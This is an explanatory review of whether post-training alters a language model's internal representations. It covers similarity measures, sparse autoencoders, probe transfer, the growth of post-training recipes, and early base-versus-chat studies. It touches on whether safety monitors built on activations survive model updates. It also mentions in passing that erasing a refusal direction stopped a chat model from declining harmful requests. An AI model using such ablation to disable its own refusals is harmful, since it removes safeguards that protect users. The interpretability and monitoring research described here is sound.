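# Does evidence that post-training barely changes a language model's internals, drawn from early chat models, hold for today's heavily post-trained models?

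## What "small change" means and how it is measured

Developers train a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is unreliable as an assistant. Post-training is all later training, and it turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example dialogues or worked solutions. Developers often then apply preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

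Post-training changes a model's behaviour, but it is less clear how much it changes the computation inside the model. The small-change claim is that post-training leaves the internal representations formed in pretraining mostly unchanged. This claim comes largely from comparisons of small open chat models with their base models in 2023 and 2024, in which tools built on the base model often worked on the chat model too. Developers have since made post-training much longer and added stages to it.

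The claim matters to anyone who monitors a model's internals. A developer might train a small classifier on a model's internal activity to flag harmful requests, then replace the model a few months later. The classifier still works if little has changed inside, but if a lot has changed, it may fail unnoticed until someone collects labelled prompts and trains a new one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained such classifiers on two open chat models, froze the classifiers, and updated the models in twelve ways. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Storing the model's weights at lower precision lowered a classifier's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with small add-on adapters did so in 43% to 54%.

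Researchers also rely on the claim when they generalise from open models to deployed systems. Laboratories keep the weights of their strongest models private, so most published work on internals uses far smaller open models. Whether those findings carry over depends partly on how much the extra post-training of deployed systems changes their internals.

### Activations and the tools that read them

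A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through several dozen layers. An activation is the vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, that the model computes for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This description owes much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Most measurements below use activations from the residual stream.

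A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation $x$. Its score is $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples and $b$ is an offset. Researchers add a steering direction to the activations, or erase it from them, while the model runs to see how the output changes. Refusal is the standard example. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work in which adding one direction made a chat model decline harmless requests and erasing it stopped the model from declining harmful ones.

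Probes and steering directions both require someone to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without that. It is a learned dictionary of many directions, called features, that rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In the version that Galichin and colleagues use, the dictionary first computes a strength for every feature and keeps only the $k$ largest, then adds up the corresponding directions:

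$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

Their dictionaries have 65,536 features, of which 100 may be active on any one token. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as Python code. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two models at once, so that researchers can see which features the models share.

### Five claims under one name

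People who write that post-training changes little may have any of the following in mind.

1. The weights, i.e. the numbers that training adjusts, moved little.
2. Given the same text, the two models compute similar activations.
3. The base model's dictionary of directions still covers the chat model's activations.
4. The same features fire in the same contexts.
5. Later layers turn the same information into answers in the same way. This last step is the readout.

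If the weights were identical, all five claims would hold. Once the weights differ at all, evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others, and each tool depends on different claims. An SAE trained on the base model is useful on the chat model only if coverage holds, and its feature labels remain accurate only if the features also fire where they used to. A steering direction works only if the later layers respond to it as before.

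Weight distance is the easiest of these to compute, usually as the length of the difference between the two sets of weights divided by the length of the original. It is also the poorest guide to the other measures. Duan's tests suggest that the direction of a change matters more than the number of weights it affects. Lower precision shifted nearly every weight a little, and the classifiers kept working. The adapters could change each weight matrix along at most 16 directions, but close to half the classifiers performed worse.

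### Similar activations

The usual measure for a pair of activations is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Length plays no part.

Take a token whose base activation is 10 units of a feature A and 1 unit of a feature B, with A and B at right angles. In chat model X the same token gives 10 units of A and 3 of B. In chat model Y it gives 10 of A and 1 of B, as before, plus 2 units of a new direction C at right angles to both. The cosines with the base activation are

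$$\text{X: } \frac{100 + 3}{\sqrt{101}\sqrt{109}} \approx 0.982, \qquad \text{Y: } \frac{100 + 1}{\sqrt{101}\sqrt{105}} \approx 0.981$$

Model X has tripled an old feature, B, and model Y has acquired a new one. These two numbers alone would suggest that both models barely changed, and by the same amount, because the A component is large and stayed the same. If B represented "this request is dangerous", tripling it could be the most important effect of safety training on model X.

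This problem is worse in real activations, because residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured the cosine between the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in a base model and the same direction in its successor. For one pair of models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used. Dividing each coordinate by its typical spread in the base model stabilized the cosine at about 0.82, so cosines from studies that skipped this step are hard to interpret.

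Averages over tokens can also mislead. Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through base and chat versions of six models and found that 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The mean can be high even when a minority of tokens change substantially, and those tokens may be the interesting ones.

To compare whole sets of activations, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA). Run $n$ texts through both models and stack the activations as the rows of two matrices, $H$ for the base model and $H'$ for the chat model, subtracting the mean of each column. Linear CKA is then

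$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\lVert H'^{\top} H \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{\top} H \rVert_F\, \lVert H'^{\top} H' \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect the formula compares two tables of dot products, one per model, between every pair of texts. Texts that lie close together in the base model should also lie close together in the chat model.

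CKA is designed to ignore any rotation of the whole space and any uniform rescaling, because it was originally meant to compare networks that started from different random weights and have no coordinates in common. This makes it unsuitable for judging whether a probe can be reused. If a chat model's activations were the base model's activations with the same large rotation applied to each, the CKA score would be 1, but a probe trained on the base model could be useless on the chat model.

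There are further reasons for caution about CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single outlying point far enough can reduce linear CKA to a very low value. Moving a larger group of points can do the same, even along a direction that the next layer ignores, leaving the network's output unchanged. They also cite an experiment with the opposite error, in which removing low-variance components hardly changed CKA but significantly reduced probe accuracy. Feature B in the example is also a low-variance component.

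### Coverage and the transfer gap

The base dictionary separates X from Y because it contains A and B but not C. It rebuilds X's activation completely, but misses about 4% of the squared length of Y's activation (4 out of 105).

For a whole set of activations the corresponding measure is unexplained variance, the share of the variation that a dictionary $D$ fails to rebuild:

$$U(D) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

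Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of activation $x_i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. No real dictionary reaches zero, even on the model it came from, so the raw number means little without a comparison. The transfer gap supplies one, with both dictionaries tested on the chat model's activations:

$$\text{transfer gap} = U(D_{base}) - U(D_{chat})$$

In model Y, with a perfect chat dictionary, the gap would be the full 4%.

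The measured gap depends partly on the text used and on the quality of the chat dictionary. A dictionary trained only on web pages does worse on conversations even when the model is the same. Galichin and colleagues tested for this by first running the base model on chat data, and found that most of the deterioration came from the change of text and a smaller part from the change of model. Their chat dictionary was trained on a quarter as much data as the base dictionaries (0.5 billion tokens against 2 billion), so the true gap is probably somewhat larger than the one they measured.

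Even a gap of zero would not rule out new concepts. A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can often approximate a new direction by mixing several old ones. Real models therefore often won't show the clear miss seen in model Y, which is a toy example.

For a probe, where higher scores are better, the transfer gap is the score of a probe trained on the chat model minus the score of the base model's probe, with both tested on the chat model. Many studies instead compare the transferred probe with its own score on the base model, and the two comparisons can disagree. Tsatsos trained a probe to separate unsafe from safe prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and applied it to the developer's chat version. Its AUC rose from 0.899 on the base model to 0.926 on the chat model, but a probe trained on the chat model reached 0.951, leaving a transfer gap of 0.025.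 Post-training had made the two kinds of prompt easier to tell apart, and the base model's probe captured only part of that improvement.

The same comparison helps show whether information has moved or vanished. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using a probe to identify which item the prompt had paired with a given name. The frozen base probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, although Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the recovered and unrecovered halves do not correspond neatly to "rotated" and "lost" information. Duan found that retraining recovered most of what the frozen classifiers had lost.

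The angle by which a direction has turned is a poor predictor of how well a probe transfers. A probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along $w$, so an activation can move a long way at right angles to $w$ without changing the score. In Tsatsos's four model families, the safe-to-unsafe direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC of the transferred probe never fell by more than 0.011 on the main test set.

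That looks much better than Duan's results, perhaps partly because of the property tested. Tsatsos's probe and Duan's most robust classifier, the one for refusal, both used the XSTest prompts. Duan's refusal classifier showed a large drop in only 8% of tests, compared with 57% for a classifier that detects personal information. A single probe that transfers well is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the representation.

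### The same features in the same contexts

Now suppose a chat model Z represents the example token as 10 units of A and 1 unit of D, where D is an old entry in the base dictionary that used to fire on other tokens. The cosine with the base activation is 0.99 and the dictionary rebuilds the activation perfectly, but D now fires on a token where it did not fire before. Galichin and colleagues measure this kind of change with an intersection ratio, which is the number of features active in both models on a token divided by the number active in at least one. Here A is active in both models, B only in the base model and D only in Z, so the ratio is one third.

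On the tokens where the two models' activations diverged (cosine below 0.9), they found ratios between 0.1 and 0.5, yet the base dictionary still rebuilt those activations fairly well. They call this combination feature drift, meaning that post-training uses old features in new places. If they are right, one of claims 3 and 4 holds and the other fails on the same tokens. The ratio is a crude measure, though. It ignores strength, so model X would score a perfect 1 even though B tripled. A trivial change can also move a weak feature across the cut-off of 100.

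Crosscoders are the other common way to test whether features match. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed them for this kind of comparison, which they call model diffing. The crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths from both models' activations together:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{base}\, a^{base} + W_{enc}^{chat}\, a^{chat} + b_{enc}\big)$$

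ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature then has two direction vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activation, and their relative lengths show whether the feature belongs mainly to one model or to both. If the pattern in the example held across many tokens, B's vector would be three times as long in model X as in the base model, and C's vector would have zero length in the base model. A crosscoder treats two features as the same if they fire on the same data, even when they point in different directions, so it can list as shared a feature that a probe trained on the base model would no longer find.

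A raw count of the "new" features this method finds can also exaggerate what chat training added. The method's training penalises the total length of the vectors to keep the dictionary sparse. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), that penalty can shrink a feature's base vector to zero even when the feature contributes to the base model, so the feature wrongly appears to be a product of chat training. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to activate on very many inputs and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

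### Readout

Two models could have identical activations at some layer and still give opposite answers, if later layers treat the same feature as a reason for "yes" in one model and for "no" in the other. No measurement at that layer would reveal the difference, so researchers have to compare what a probe can extract with what the model answers.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this for six open base models and their post-trained versions. One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. Several base models made little use of that information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. In another test, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Post-training made these answers worse on average,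 although probes still separated the two classes well.

When a probe finds the right answer inside a model that outputs the wrong one, this does not prove that the information was lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose a model always scores the first of two answers 0, and scores the second −1 when that answer is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model always picks the first answer, yet its scores always show which answer is right. The error comes from how the scores rank the answers, and showing that a layer had discarded information would take a different experiment.

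Readout is itself computation, so a change in it also changes activations somewhere, usually later in the prompt. How much change a study finds therefore depends on which tokens it measures. In the three models for which Laubrock had a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, linear CKA between the base and post-trained versions was 0.97 to 0.999 on the tokens of the text being judged, but 0.44 to 0.99 at the position where the answer forms. A study that sampled only ordinary text would have found almost no change in these models. Laubrock adds that linear CKA overstates similarity with 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions, so the contrast between the two positions is stronger evidence than the values near 1.

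## How post-training has grown since 2023

The early comparisons used chat models such as Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all from 2023, which had gone through very little post-training by today's standards. Developers have since moved some of the post-training material into pretraining, so "base model" can now refer to a model that has already trained on such material.

### The recipe of 2023

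Vicuna is the simplest case. A group of university researchers took LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. This was SFT and nothing else. SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is

$$L_{SFT} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token. Developers usually count only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to write the assistant's side of a conversation.

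Meta used even fewer examples for Llama 2 Chat, 27,540, most of them from paid annotators. It then collected more than a million comparisons, in which annotators picked the better of two answers. Meta used these to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then trained the chat model to give answers with high predicted ratings. It did this in five rounds. When Meta used reinforcement learning, it penalized the model for moving far from its starting point.

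Many developers have since dropped the separate reward model in favour of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly:

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's probability for the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one, rises above the same ratio in the frozen copy. A larger $\beta$ generally keeps the model closer to that copy.

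Mistral AI disclosed the least. It trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on public instruction datasets and did not say how many examples it used.

### Two current recipes

OLMo is a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data and code along with the weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three stages of post-training: SFT, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The SFT mixture contained 939,344 conversations, 34 times as many examples as Meta used for Llama 2 Chat.

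For the next generation, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for two epochs on about 2.25 million SFT examples that give a chain of reasoning before the answer. They then used DPO on 200,000 preference pairs, followed by RLVR.

In RLVR the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program scores them. It might compare a mathematical result with the known solution, or run code against test cases. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues use, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

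$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)$$

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues ran this training for 750 steps, released the model, then continued to 2,300 steps for version 3.1. Performance was still improving when they ran out of compute.

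Apertus, a Swiss public project, is similarly open. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe five stages for the 8-billion-parameter model. The number of weight updates below for SFT is calculated from the token count and batch size; the paper reports the other numbers directly.

| Stage | Training material | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3,707,851 text examples, plus a much larger pool of images and some speech | about 38,000 |
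| Long-context SFT | A mixture with inputs of up to 262,144 tokens | 4,200 |
| RLVR | 349,300 prompts, mainly mathematics, instructions, code and puzzles | 480 |
| Online DPO | About 243,000 prompts, with 12 of the model's own answers to each | 948 |
| Charter alignment | 8,354 prompts that raise questions of values | 117 |

Imitation accounts for more than 95% of the updates here, although discussions of modern post-training focus mostly on reinforcement learning. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, also falls from $6 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in DPO and $10^{-7}$ in the charter stage. If weight changes are what alter the internals, SFT is the first stage to examine, and Laubrock did find that answers changed during SFT in two models with stage checkpoints.

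Developers have not settled on an order for the stages. Ettinger and colleagues put DPO before reinforcement learning because they got larger gains that way, while Xu and colleagues put it after. Not every part of post-training has grown, since both projects use fewer preference pairs than Meta collected in 2023. Models now do the judging that people did in 2023.

Short reinforcement learning runs are common elsewhere too. Alibaba reported that its largest Qwen3 model went through 170 steps of reasoning training on about 4,000 problems. It trained the smaller Qwen3 models mostly by distillation.

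### Learning from other models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs or output probabilities of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. Vicuna was already trained on conversations with ChatGPT, but newer models learn from more teachers and different kinds of text. Ettinger and colleagues used reasoning traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek R1. For DPO, instead of having people or models judge individual answers, they mostly used Qwen3 32B's answer as the chosen one and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B's answer as the rejected one. Xu and colleagues generated reasoning traces with four models from four developers, and built a pool of answers from 24 models for the preference training of their larger model.

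In the charter stage, Apertus 1.5 8B is also trained on its own token probabilities. The model answers a prompt, and a judge model compares the answer with the project's published charter of values and writes feedback. Apertus then scores its original answer token by token with the feedback added to the prompt, which shifts the probabilities towards a version that fits the charter better. Training teaches the model to give those shifted probabilities without the feedback. Because the targets come from the same model with a longer prompt, this should change the internals less than training it to imitate a different model would.

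### Share of the total compute

Post-training the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna took about a day on eight GPUs, or roughly 200 GPU-hours. Meta had used about 135,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the underlying model, so post-training added around 0.1% to that total. The share was still small in December 2024, when DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that post-training accounted for 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million GPU-hours (0.2%).

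The share then rose quickly. Based on the durations and GPU counts that Ettinger and colleagues give for each phase of OLMo 3 32B, training the base model took about 1.04 million GPU-hours. The extra reinforcement learning for version 3.1 ran for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is 11% of the base model's total, without counting SFT, DPO or the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 had used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, but it gave no precise figures.

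These compute shares overstate how much extra learning takes place. In reinforcement learning, much of the GPU time goes to generating answers, and the weights change only in the update that follows. A hundredfold rise in the compute share therefore does not imply a hundredfold rise in any measurement of the model's internals.

### How the new ingredients could change a model's internals

More updates can change a model more, but only if they teach it something new. SFT on text to which the model already assigns high probability produces small gradients and changes the model little. Developers now select against such text. For example, Xu and colleagues had an auxiliary model attempt each mathematics problem eight times and kept a teacher model's reasoning trace only if all eight attempts failed.

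Training on text from another model may also change a model's internals. A base model has features that help it predict human writing. To predict a reasoning model's text, it may also need to track whether the current approach has failed or whether the trace is about to backtrack, which predicting ordinary web pages seldom requires. It might do this by reusing old features in new places, known as feature drift, or by developing new ones. Such training can also stop helping, as Ettinger and colleagues found when further SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B made their SFT model worse.

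Pretraining and SFT both favour text that resembles existing text, a constraint that RLVR removes. RLVR on mathematics gives the same reward to any text that ends in the right answer, so over a long run the reasoning could drift towards patterns that appear in no corpus, and the model's internal features could change too. In 2023, Meta limited this drift with a penalty. Ettinger and colleagues left out the equivalent term because it restricts updates, and reported no resulting instability. However, RLVR can only reinforce answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, and it makes comparatively few, usually small updates. I would not try to guess from first principles which of these effects is larger.

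New kinds of input may be the easiest change to miss. Apertus 1.5 marks the output of tools with tokens that had no role in its predecessor, and its training includes images, speech and very long documents. A comparison that runs short web text through two models tests none of this. Xu and colleagues found that after SFT on sequences of 16,384 tokens, the 8B model's score at 262,144 tokens on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs, fell from 54.8 to 8.3. Its scores on short inputs did not change, so a study of short prompts would have missed a large change in the model. They added the long-context stage to repair the damage.

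### Base models have already seen instructions

Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining on selected data, and it increasingly resembles post-training. OLMo 3's mid-training mixture has 100 billion tokens, including about 8.3 billion tokens of reasoning traces and 6.1 billion of instructions with answers. Llama 2 Chat's SFT used 27,540 examples of at most 4,096 tokens each, repeated over two passes, for a total of at most 0.23 billion tokens. The OLMo 3 "base" model was therefore trained on at least sixty times as much assistant-like text as Llama 2 Chat was during SFT.

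Some data used to post-train one generation of models is used to pretrain the next. OLMo 2's SFT used a variant of the public Tülu 3 mixture, and OLMo 3's mid-training, which counts as part of pretraining, included 1.1 billion tokens of an expanded Tülu 3 mixture.

Mid-training raised the OLMo 3 7B base model's score on a group of mathematics benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8. Most of that gain probably comes from the mathematical data in the mixture, but instructions and reasoning traces also helped. Ettinger and colleagues compared two mixtures of equal size, one with and one without this data, and found that including it raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and improved scores on every other group of benchmarks.

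Mid-training complicates any comparison of a base model with its chat version. If their internals are similar, post-training may change little, or mid-training may have already made the changes. Mid-training is one possible reason Qwen2.5 has an unusually small transfer gap. A fairer test would compare the chat model with the checkpoint from before mid-training, which OLMo 3's developers release but most others do not. Even the ordinary comparison is impossible for some models, such as Qwen3 32B, whose base version Alibaba never released.

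Post-training still introduces the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Ettinger and colleagues tried including these markers in mid-training, but the base model began to emit them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer parse the output. They then replaced the markers with plain line breaks. Any changes tied to the markers should therefore still show up between the base and chat models.

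### Pretraining has grown too

Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus was trained on 15 trillion for version 1.0 and 4 trillion more for version 1.5, or about 19 trillion in total. Its main SFT stage adds about 159 billion tokens, but most of these encode images and only about 12 billion are text. Counting only text, Apertus's SFT stage used at least fifty times as many tokens as Llama 2's. As a share of pretraining tokens, SFT text grew perhaps sixfold, from at most 0.01% to about 0.07%.

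It isn't obvious whether to measure post-training by its absolute amount or by its ratio to pretraining. How far the weights move after pretraining depends on the number and size of the later updates, not on how many tokens came before, which favours the absolute amount. But a model with more pretraining may already have the features that post-training requires, in which case the ratio is the better guide.

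An experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gives some idea of how much post-training overwrites. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with several thousand documents inserted, and measured how much more likely each document became compared with a matched document that they had left out. After the full official post-training recipe of SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR, an average of 89% of the effect remained. By contrast, documents inserted near the start of mid-training kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that stage. The post-training result fits the small-change claim, but it measures the probabilities that a small model assigns to text, which give little direct evidence about activations. The recipe also predates the long reasoning runs.

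### What frontier laboratories do not disclose

None of these figures are available for the most capable models. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each underwent "substantial post-training", but its summaries don't give the number of examples or steps, the amount of compute, or the order of the stages. OpenAI and Google have also tended to omit such figures from their reports on flagship models.

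Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes character training, which shapes a model's personality and manner, as essential at leading laboratories but largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. It uses the same techniques as other post-training, with narrower goals. Its effect on internals could be small, or it could reorganise the features that safety researchers most want to monitor. Open recipes provide little evidence either way, because neither OLMo 3 nor Apertus 1.5 has a comparable stage, unless the 117 updates of charter alignment count as one.

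The table sets the disclosed recipes side by side.

| | Early chat models (2023) | Current open models (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 27,540 (Llama 2 Chat), about 70,000 (Vicuna) | 2.25 million (OLMo 3 Think 32B), 3.7 million for text alone (Apertus 1.5) |
| Who wrote the answers | Paid annotators, or ChatGPT | Mostly other open models, often with long reasoning |
| Preference data | Over a million human comparisons (Llama 2 Chat), none (Vicuna) | 200,000 to 250,000 prompts, with models in place of human judges |
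| Reinforcement learning | Learned reward model, with a penalty for drift (Llama 2 Chat) | Mostly checkable answers, for 180 to 2,300 steps; no drift penalty in OLMo 3 |
| Post-training compute relative to pretraining | About 0.1% (Vicuna) | Over 10% (OLMo 3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Pretraining | 1 to 2 trillion tokens | About 6 trillion (OLMo 3), 17 to 19 trillion (Apertus 1.5) |
| Base model's training text | Mainly web pages, books and code | The same, plus instructions and worked reasoning (OLMo 3) |
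| Contexts in post-training | Conversations of up to a few thousand tokens | Tool use, long reasoning, and in Apertus 1.5 images, speech and inputs of up to 262,144 tokens |

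## What the early comparisons of base and chat models found

The claim that post-training barely changes a model's internals rests mainly on a few studies from 2024 and early 2025. Each tested whether something found in a base model (a circuit, a dictionary, a single direction) still worked after post-training. It usually did, and the main exceptions were refusal and the Gemma v1 2B model, on which dictionaries failed completely.

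### Entity tracking in LLaMA

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied one skill, entity tracking, in LLaMA-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Entity tracking means remembering which object goes with which label. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (e.g. "The apple is in Box F") and ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be correct 14% of the time.

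Of the three fine-tuned models, Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat's training used small add-on adapters, while FLoat's updated all the weights. Training on arithmetic improved performance on the box task far more than training on conversations did.

Prakash and colleagues looked for the attention heads LLaMA uses to solve the task, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a prompt, then ran it again with the signal between two components replaced by the signal from a scrambled prompt. If this lowered the probability of the right answer, they counted the connection as important. They found a circuit of 72 heads that work in sequence. One group gathers information around the earlier mention of the box, a second works out the position of the matching object,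 a third carries that position to the end of the prompt, and the last uses it to fetch the object. LLaMA therefore mainly tracks the right object's position in the text, and looks up what the object is only at the end.

They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, LLaMA's 72 heads only | Share kept |
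|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, adapters | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% at most, so the circuit clearly survived. But the last column overstates how much the circuit explains. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the old circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of them. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the heads in LLaMA's circuit. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so Prakash and colleagues call the change enhancement rather than a new mechanism.

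In their most original test, they ran the same prompt through LLaMA and Goat, and replaced the output of selected heads in LLaMA with the output of the same heads in Goat. They did the same with FLoat. Replacing the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model, and replacing the heads that carry the position also helped substantially. If fine-tuning had changed how the heads encode information, LLaMA's later layers could not have used the replaced outputs, and accuracy should have fallen.

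I find the smaller of these gains more informative. The fetching heads feed almost directly into the model's answer, so transplanting their output is close to transplanting the answer itself. But a transplanted position helps only if LLaMA's own fetching heads can use it, and evidently they could.

These findings come from one task. The exchange involved only the two arithmetic models, and Vicuna, the only chat model of the three, had hardly improved at the task. Prakash and colleagues say that researchers will need to test more tasks and models to learn whether such stability is typical.

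### Dictionaries on Mistral and Qwen

A feature dictionary is meant to cover everything a layer represents, whereas a circuit covers one skill. Later in 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on each model in three pairs of base and chat models, using the same middle layer for both models in a pair. They used the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and other documents, as the training text.

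They then replaced the chat model's activations at that layer with each dictionary's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. The loss below is the average negative log probability of the correct token, so lower is better. The figures exclude tokens with very large activations (fewer than 1% of the total), which the transferred dictionaries could not reconstruct.

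| Chat model | Dictionary spliced in | Loss | Variance explained | Features active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 1.70 | | |
| | From the chat model | 1.78 | 69.2% | 101 |
| | From the base model | 1.80 | 60.9% | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | None | 2.99 | | |
| | From the chat model | 3.42 | 76.1% | 27 |
| | From the base model | 3.23 | 59.2% | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | None | 3.13 | | |
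| | From the chat model | 3.19 | 79.1% | 60 |
| | From the base model | 10.12 | −1,499% | 219 |

On Mistral, the base dictionary is almost as good as the chat model's own when judged by loss, but the transfer gap in variance is 8.3 percentage points.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scale. Deleting the layer's activations raises Mistral's loss to 10.37, which makes 1.78 and 1.80 look identical. Comparing the errors is fairer. The base dictionary adds about a quarter more loss than the chat dictionary (0.10 versus 0.08), though rounding makes that ratio imprecise. It also misses about a quarter more variance (39.1% versus 30.8%).

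On Qwen, the two measures do disagree. The base dictionary reconstructs much less of the activations but gives the lower loss. This can happen because explained variance depends on the size of the errors, whatever their consequences, while an error affects the loss only if later layers would have used the missing information to predict the text at hand. Chat training may add a large component to the activations that has little bearing on the next word of a web page.

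Losing that component might even help. Qwen's chat version predicts the Pile much worse than its base version does (a loss of 2.99 against 2.29), so a dictionary that drops whatever chat training added could make the model predict more like the base version. Consistent with this explanation, splicing in the base dictionary lowered the Qwen chat model's loss on users' instructions from 4.20 to 3.69. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into losses on that text, because chat training usually doesn't teach a model to predict the user's side of a conversation. But if the explanation is right, a low loss shows that the base model's computation survives inside the chat model, not that the base dictionary captures what chat training added, which may be the part a safety monitor needs.

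Transfer also worked less well from chat to base. On the base version of Mistral, the chat dictionary explained 52.6% of the variance, compared with 68.1% for the base model's own dictionary. This gap was nearly twice as large as the gap for transfer from base to chat.

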